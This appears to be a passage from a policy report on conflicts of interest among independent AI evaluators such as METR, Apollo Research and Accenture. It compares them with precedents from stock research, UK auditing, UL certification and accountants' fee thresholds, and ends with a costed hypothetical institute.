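METR has gradually gained more control over what it publishes, though its terms still vary by project. Anthropic's older terms gave it the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. The reviewers had started work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could say whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it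 could and could not discuss.

These rights prevent a developer from hiding a bad verdict or making a verdict look better supported than it is. They do less to help an assessor defend a verdict the developer dislikes. Suppose METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, and the developer removed most of the evidence as commercially sensitive. METR could publish its conclusion and say that the evidence was missing. The developer could reply that METR had offered little support, and outsiders could not tell who was right. A neutral person with access to the unredacted report, such as a regulator, could settle the dispute, but METR's agreements with developers cannot create that role.

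METR also forbids its employees to use non-public information when commenting on developers, even informally, under confidentiality rules it summarized in February 2026. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer supplied it, and they refer to it by a code name such as "playful-panda".

Developers would probably share much less without such rules, which also stop a careless remark from moving markets or helping a competitor. The drawback is that a METR researcher will give a journalist the same answer whether or not they have seen something worrying at a developer. Outsiders therefore can't assume that METR would have spoken up if it knew of a problem, unless it has published an assessment that covers the point.

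An evaluator's security also affects how much access it gets. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A developer that wants to give an evaluator less access can cite such incidents, sometimes with good reason.

### Evaluators that charge fees

Apollo Research believes that evaluators should be paid fairly and, unlike METR, generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organizations whose models it tests or expects to test. Apollo presents this arrangement as temporary, until the field has matured and other ways of paying evaluators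 become practical.

A good argument for Apollo's approach is that a fee buys a defined piece of work, and once Apollo has done it, neither side owes the other anything. After a grant or a gift of credits, the evaluator may feel grateful or hope for another. Apollo's rules are also close to the payment conditions in California's SB 813. Their main gap is that the published version doesn't limit the share of Apollo's income that may come from one client. An evaluator that earned 60% of its income from a single developer could follow all of these rules and still be unable to risk displeasing that developer.

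Accenture, a consulting firm, has a different mix of ties to the developer it evaluates. In September, Anthropic chose it to place evaluators inside Anthropic, where they will test and attack its models, assess whether the models behave as intended, and check their safeguards. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

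Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Its reason was that neither exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The fee may be the least important of these ties. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture would pass any test that limited a client's share of revenue to 10% or 15%. But Accenture makes much of its money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. If its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, its consultants would have to explain to clients why Accenture had installed it for them. A rule based only on what Anthropic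 paid for evaluation would not cover this conflict.

A month later Anthropic said it wants evaluators that do not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's size helps it meet the financial part of this test. Whether METR meets the operational part is debatable. Its six embedded employees use Anthropic's equipment and desks, and they make up about a sixth of METR's staff, if Gyges is right that METR has around 35. Accountants would worry about a firm that earned a sixth of its fees from one client. METR's tie to Anthropic is through staff rather than money, but if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have to find other work for those six employees.

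### FrontierMath and undisclosed funding

Evaluators now disclose these arrangements partly because Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, at first did not. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day. It later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see most of the solutions.

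Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The version of o3 publicly released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, but OpenAI's December result came from a different version of the model and a different set of problems, and OpenAI may have allowed its model more computing power. The late disclosure harmed people who had to interpret the 25% score in December, because they would have read it more cautiously if they had known then that OpenAI owned the test.

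Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying and who would see their work. It published a description of OpenAI's rights over FrontierMath and arranged for OpenAI not to receive the solutions to 50 of the problems. If a model did much better on the other problems than on those 50, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it had had access to the answers. Epoch also disclosed OpenAI's funding when it later produced a harder set of problems.

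These changes dealt with secrecy and access to the answers, but OpenAI went on paying. That was probably the right priority for a benchmark, because anyone who knows who paid for a test can discount its results, and the 50 withheld solutions provide a check that does not depend on trusting Epoch. An assessor's overall verdict on a company is harder to protect this way because it has no equivalent of those solutions.

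### Careers, friendships and shares

People who can test advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI, but she left too long ago for a 12-month waiting period like California's to apply. Gyges is more concerned with connections within the smaller field of AI safety funding, and notes that several prominent METR employees previously held senior positions at Coefficient Giving. That organization's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Rules about moving directly between a developer and its auditor would not cover such connections.

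METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on the companies concerned. At least one report has disclosed that METR's staff have social ties to employees of AI companies. But such a general statement leaves out most of what a reader would want to know, such as whether a staff member has a former classmate at Anthropic or lives with the engineer whose work is under review. METR could protect its employees' privacy and still say whether anyone with a close personal tie had worked on the assessment.

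Anthropic may also offer jobs to embedded evaluators, because it will learn which of them it would like to hire. California bans people from negotiating for such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

Shares are easier to regulate because an assessor either owns them or does not. They also create an unusually direct conflict of interest. An evaluator with $200,000 of shares in a developer would lose $10,000 if a critical report reduced their value by 5%. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organization from evaluating it, and Anthropic says its evaluators should own no equity in the company. Apollo's rule still allows the excluded employee's colleagues to do the evaluation, so it relies on that employee having no influence over them.

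Neither rule covers shares that an evaluator's backers own. Irregular, a company that tests models' security for developers, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI, which has used Irregular's tests. Its stake in OpenAI is presumably worth far more than its stake in Irregular, so it would lose money overall if a harsh report from Irregular damaged OpenAI. There is no sign that Sequoia has tried to influence any test, but an investor can have more power over an evaluator than a donor does, particularly if it has a seat on the board.

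### What a ban on fees would change

The table compares the ties of METR, Apollo Research and Accenture, as far as they and Anthropic have described them.

| Channel | METR | Apollo Research | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Takes none from AI companies | Charges a market rate that does not depend on the result | Anthropic pays directly |
| Donations and investment | Foundations, individuals and public bodies, but no frontier companies or their employees | No other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates | It and Anthropic each plan to invest at least $1 billion |
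| Credits and other business | Free credits for evaluations, research and engineering | Published norms do not mention credits | Largest user of Claude Code |
| Access to unreleased models | With developers' consent; six employees work at Anthropic | With clients' consent | Access like an employee's at Anthropic |
| Publication | Varies by project, from a full veto to redactions only | Redacts sensitive information and refuses work that would misrepresent its results | No agreed standards for reporting |
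| Staff ties | Discloses social ties to developers' employees | Published norms do not mention job moves | Evaluators work alongside Anthropic's staff |
| Shares | Reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest | Excludes individuals with a financial interest | Anthropic says evaluators should own none of its shares |

A ban on fees from developers would hardly affect METR. Apollo would have to find donors or public money. Anthropic could no longer pay Accenture for evaluation, but Accenture would still use Claude and advise clients on AI. Developers could still edit reports or hire the people who wrote them, and evaluators' backers could keep their investments. Unless the ban also covered credits, it might encourage developers to give those instead of money, and credits are harder to value.

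Access would remain the most serious of these ties. METR has shown that an evaluator can replace developers' fees with donations, and it could use its $71 million in commitments to buy many credits, but donors cannot give it access to unreleased models.

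## Can separation inside one organization work?

An evaluator that needs developers' cooperation can try to keep that need from influencing its verdicts by separating its staff. Its researchers and red-teamers would keep working closely with developers, while other staff, who gain nothing from that work, would judge the developers' models. Supporters of combining the roles rely on this kind of separation. Investment banks and accounting firms have tried it under regulators' supervision, so there is some evidence on whether it works.

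### Seven tools, from disclosure to separate ownership

If an evaluation group earns fees for attacking a developer's safeguards and also gives verdicts on that developer, its weakest option is to keep the fees and disclose them. Disclosure helps readers who can consult another assessor or check the evidence, but few readers of an AI assessment can do either.

Recusal takes a person with a conflict of interest off an assessment. If an evaluator's husband works for the developer, a colleague takes over. This works well for shares, friendships and other personal ties, but not for the fees developers pay, because everyone in the group benefits from them.

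A cooling-off period is a recusal that ends on a fixed date. It weakens loyalty to former colleagues and pride in past work, but it doesn't stop someone from hoping for a job with the developer. It also wastes knowledge, because after the two years common in accreditation standards, someone who understood a developer's safeguards may know only those of obsolete models.

An organization can go further by separating the assessors' staffing and pay from the red team's. The assessors do no other work for the developer, and nobody on the red team sets their pay, promotes them or sees their drafts, so they gain nothing personally if the developer renews its red-teaming contract. But both teams still answer to a chief executive who needs the contract and can cut the assessors' budget.

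A separate board limits the chief executive's power. Its outside members can protect the assessors' budget, oversee their pay and settle disputes over what to publish. But they mostly see what the staff show them, and they may owe their seats to the chief executive.

A separate legal entity has its own accounts, contracts and directors, which makes hidden subsidies easier to find. But the parent still controls the entity if it can replace those directors. For much the same reason, the ISO bans on consultancy extend to bodies that a certifier controls.

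If the research group and the assessor have separate owners, no common owner controls both or profits from the developer's goodwill. But however separate they are, the developer may still choose the assessor, pay it and decide what it can see.

### Stock research after the 2003 settlement

In the 1990s, American investment banks employed analysts who advised investors on which shares to buy. The same banks earned fees for selling shares or arranging mergers for the companies those analysts covered. SEC examiners found that many banks based analysts' pay largely on banking profits. According to an SEC complaint, the analyst Jack Grubman published a "buy" rating on a company the same day he told colleagues that it deserved an "underperform", and he called the company a "pig". Grubman neither admitted nor denied the charges.

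Ten firms settled with regulators in April 2003, and two more followed in 2004. Donaldson (2003), in *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*, described the terms to the Senate as the SEC's chairman:

- Research and banking had to be physically separate, with their own reporting lines, budgets, and legal and compliance staff.
- Bankers could not evaluate analysts, influence their pay or choose which companies they covered.
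- Analysts' pay had to depend significantly on the quality and accuracy of their research.
- Analysts could not help to win banking business, and firewalls restricted communication between the two sides.
- A monitor acceptable to the SEC would review each firm's compliance after 18 months.
- Each firm had to publish its analysts' ratings and forecasts every quarter, and buy research for its customers from at least three independent firms for five years.

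The original ten firms paid $875 million in penalties and profits they had to give up, another $432.5 million for the independent research, and $80 million for investor education. The settlement required research and banking to have separate staff and pay but left both under the same board and owners.

Other banks were not part of the settlement but came under new industry rules, which banned tying analysts' pay to particular deals and restricted bankers' review of research reports. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarizes a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that covered 1998 to 2009. The study measured bias by comparing each analyst's recommendation with the median for the same stock. Before the settlement, analysts at both groups of banks were too favourable to companies that their employers did banking work for. Afterwards,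 this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 settlement banks but remained strong at the others.

This is the best evidence that separation inside one organization can work. It is less clear why it worked, because the settlement banks received both stricter walls and a public punishment. Larocque and the other researchers emphasize the punishment, which led those banks to expect worse consequences for biased research. The remaining bias at those banks came from analysts who had been there before the settlement. Their replacements showed none, while new analysts at other banks were biased, which suggests that the settlement banks had also changed how they hired or trained people.

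Other studies found less complete success. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that a banking relationship no longer made a favourable recommendation more likely, but that analysts with such a relationship were still reluctant to issue negative ones. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017) studied analysts whose employers were advising on a merger. Measured over the 180 days around the merger announcement, these analysts' excess optimism fell more in the United States than in countries where the settlement did not directly apply, but the evidence for the 90 days before the announcement was mixed.

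An AI assessor behind a similar wall might stop overpraising a developer but still avoid saying anything damaging. Leniency can take this form, as when METR chose to leave some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report.

The reforms may also have had drawbacks. Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations became less informative overall, though part of the reason may be that many firms moved from a five-point rating scale to a three-point one. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* cites research by Guan, Lu and Wong showing that an unusually large number of top-ranked analysts left the profession after the settlement changed how banks paid them. AI evaluators could lose staff even more easily, since developers already offer them higher pay.

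In *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, partly because a 2015 industry rule covered the same conflicts. A court has since approved the change, according to *Time to Move On* by Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. FINRA wrote the 2015 rule and applies it to more than 250 other firms. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that the rule, unlike the settlement, does not require a chaperone for every communication between analysts and bankers. Cook replied that in 2014 analysts at several settlement banks, and at one bank outside the settlement, had improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares. Separation had therefore failed to stop some misconduct even with chaperones. But this does not show that FINRA's rule works better, and Larocque found that the earlier industry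 rules had largely failed at large banks outside the settlement.

Regulators could detect bias among stock analysts because several analysts covered the same stock, and their ratings could be compared with each other and with later prices. An AI assessor may be the only outsider to have seen a model, so a failure of its internal separation could go unnoticed for years. A second assessor would help. The settlement took a similar approach by requiring banks to supply independent research alongside their own.

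### Britain's largest audit firms

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC introduced a separate board as well as separate staff and pay. In 2019, after several large companies failed, Britain's competition authority complained that firms whose main business was not auditing were carrying out audits. In 2020, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published principles for what it called operational separation. The four firms agreed to follow them, although no law required it.

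The current version, the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), requires each firm to have an audit board with an independent chair and a majority of independent members. At least one independent member must not also be an independent non-executive of the wider firm. A committee of the independent members oversees audit partners' pay and promotion. The board can object to the choice of the head of audit or seek that person's removal, but it does not appoint them.

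Under the FRC's *Operational separation of audit practices* (2021), at least 75% of an audit practice's revenue must come from audit work. The practice publishes its own profit and loss account, and neither side of the firm may persistently subsidize the other. Tax and valuation specialists can stay outside the practice and help with audits if they charge an ordinary commercial price. After reviewing the firms' plans, the FRC also banned referral fees and rewards for passing sales to other departments.

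The FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) reported that all four firms met the 2024 deadline. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) judged them materially compliant, though only two underwent a full assessment this year and the other two attested to their own compliance. For the second year running, at least 89% of the audits the regulator inspected at each firm needed no more than limited improvements.

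It is hard to tell how much of this is due to separation. BDO, a smaller firm outside the scheme, reached only 50%, but Forvis Mazars, also outside it, improved over five years. Over the same period, the regulator changed its supervision, new quality management rules took effect, and the firms spent heavily on quality. CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?*, a review based on talks with the firms and their independent board members, also found the effect difficult to isolate. The people it consulted generally had favourable views, but they had built the system or sat on its boards.

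The inspections also measure how well auditors did their work, which is not quite the same as whether they were biased. Across all firms, 36% of inspections that looked at ethics and independence produced at least one finding, down from 53% the year before. EY and PwC both had such findings.

Operational separation was meant to keep audit partners focused on audits. It did not reduce their dependence on the companies they audit, which still pay them. It may even have increased it, because an audit practice that must earn three-quarters of its revenue from audits has less income from other work. An AI assessor that separated its assessment team from its other work would face the same problem if developers paid for the assessments.

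Cost is another obstacle. The four firms told CPIA that new structures and good board members were expensive. They said the most effort went into deciding which specialists belonged inside the ring-fence and what to charge for the others. Firms doubted that smaller competitors could manage full separation. An evaluation group with 40 employees could recruit a few outsiders to oversee assessments, but it might have only two people who understand biological risks, and both might already be advising developers.

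The British regulator also cannot compel the firms to continue the separation. The government abandoned its planned audit bill in January 2026, along with a proposed power to force a full break-up. The independent board members warned CPIA not to overstate their influence, because executives still largely run the audit practices.

### UL's three organizations

UL, the American product-safety group whose mark appears on many electrical goods, now consists of three separate legal entities. It began in 1894 as a testing laboratory backed by insurers.

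UL Research Institutes is a nonprofit that does safety research. It is the sole member of a second nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, which makes it similar to an owner. UL Standards & Engagement publishes safety standards, which committees of manufacturers, regulators, testers and consumer representatives help to write. It also controls UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products and sells software and advice.

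UL Solutions has its own board and has been listed on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024. Manufacturers pay for its services. In the share offering, the nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement sold part of its stake for roughly $950 million, and UL Solutions received none of the money. The nonprofit kept control through shares with ten votes each. Dividends and share sales help fund the two nonprofits' work.

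The three bodies are therefore legally separate but not independently owned. If UL Standards & Engagement adopted a standard that required more testing, UL Solutions, which it controls, could earn more. Outsiders on the committees limit this danger, and so do competing laboratories such as Intertek, which can certify products to UL's standards. UL Solutions also has tens of thousands of customers, so losing any one of them would usually do it little harm.

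An AI group could easily copy UL's legal structure, but it would have only a handful of large customers. If it also relied on profits from assessments to fund its research, losing one developer could hurt both the assessments and the research. UL's example supports keeping research, standards and certification in one family of organizations, but it doesn't show how much bias the legal boundaries prevent.

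### The accountants' 15% threshold

None of these structures limits how much an assessor may earn from one client, but the international accountants' code does. If a public interest entity, such as a listed company or a bank, provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board or audit committee. It must also consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion on the second year. After five consecutive years above 15%, the firm must resign as auditor unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and the firm has no duty to resign.

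The calculation includes both audit and consulting fees, so a firm cannot avoid the threshold by charging little for audits and a lot for consulting. But the rule measures the whole firm's dependence on a client. Enron's $52 million was less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, although losing Enron would have seriously hurt the partners who served it. The code therefore also includes a check on how much a particular partner or office depends on a client. A large AI assessor would need the same check on its teams.

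The rule does not fit a research nonprofit well because grants and free computing credits are not fees. But its principle is easy to adapt by counting everything of value that an organization receives from a developer.

### An institute with a $20 million budget

A hypothetical research institute has an annual budget of $20 million. It receives $12 million in grants, and one developer pays it $5 million for red-teaming and gives it free credits with a list price of $3 million. The institute has 50 employees, who cost an average of $250,000 each, and 15 of them do the red-teaming. It now wants to become an IVO and assess that developer.

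The developer supplies $5 million of the institute's $17 million income (29%), or $8 million of $20 million (40%) if the credits are counted. Under a literal reading of the accountants' rule, its share is 100%, because it is the institute's only source of fees. Dropping the red-teaming would not bring the share under 15%, since the credits alone would be 20% of the remaining $15 million. To keep both the red-teaming and the credits and stay under 15%, the institute would need a budget of more than $53 million.

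The institute might still meet SB 813's criteria. It has the expertise, and the law permits market-rate payment that does not depend on the result. But the developer could decline to renew the red-teaming contract after a harsh assessment. California's Government Operations Agency has not yet decided whether that possibility makes the contract a forbidden condition or only a conflict to manage. The agency must also decide whether it can designate the institute as an IVO for other developers while excluding it from assessing this one.

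ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, requires a certifier to identify threats to its impartiality, including financial ones, and show how it eliminates or minimizes them. It has no percentage limit either, but an accreditation body would probably find 40% hard to accept. If the red team had also helped to design fixes, the standard's ban on consultancy would very likely exclude the whole institute. The institute would also have few published requirements to certify against.

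### What it would cost to fix

The institute could make the changes below. The costs are invented too, and are based on $1 million of the credits going to testing the developer's models and $2 million to the institute's own research. If the institute had to pay for the research credits, it would buy only half as many.

| Change | Yearly cost | What California's agency has yet to settle |
|---|---|---|
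| Publish the fees, the credits and their uses | $100,000 in staff time | Whether an IVO must publish the amounts |
| Pay for credits used in its own research | $1 million, plus the loss of some experiments | Whether free credits count as payment, access or operational dependence |
| Cut red-teaming for the developer to $1 million | $1 million after savings on pay, 12 jobs, and early knowledge of the developer's safeguards | Whether to limit an IVO's other income from a developer it assesses |
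| Make red-teamers wait two years before assessing the developer | No money, but the assessment loses the people who know the safeguards best | Whether to require a wait, and for how long |
| Give the assessment team its own outside board | $250,000, and slower decisions | Whether separation inside one organization is enough |
| Move assessment into a separate nonprofit | $1 million for its own offices, security, lawyers and accounts, plus daily contact with researchers | Whether to examine the ties of an IVO's parent or former parent |

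The first five changes would keep everything in one institute and cost $2.35 million a year, about 12% of its budget. Until the institute found new grants to fill the gap, the developer would then supply $2 million of $14 million, or 14%, just under the accountants' threshold. AB 1405 could still bar the whole institute from auditing the developer's red-teaming.

Creating a separate nonprofit could cost less. The institute would transfer 12 researchers who had not worked for the developer, along with the $3 million in grants that pay them. The new body would need another $1.25 million for overhead and a board. The old institute could keep its red-teaming contract and its credits because it would no longer certify anyone. The new body would probably avoid AB 1405's ban on self-review, since a different organization had done the red-teaming.

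The main drawback would be a loss of expertise. Twelve people might include only two or three specialists in each kind of risk, and losing one of them could badly weaken the new body. It could hire the institute's researchers as subcontractors when assessing other developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia when one auditor lacks enough expertise. When assessing this developer, however, the new body would have to find help elsewhere or do without.

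A small assessor also reaches a limit on funding from any one developer sooner. With $4.25 million in grants, the new body could accept at most $750,000 a year from one developer under a 15% limit. The $1 million in credits needed to test the developer's models would exceed that amount, unless the agency treated them as part of access. Otherwise, the new body would have to buy some of the credits itself or use money from a common pool.

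The institute should not control the new certifier's board. ISO/IEC 17065 would let the institute own the certifier if the two did not share managers or decision-makers, but an owner that earns $5 million a year from a developer has a reason to replace directors who are strict with that developer. The foundations that supply the grants could appoint the first directors instead. If those foundations also paid for most of the institute's research, the agency would have to decide whether that tie mattered, and SB 813's criteria do not mention it.
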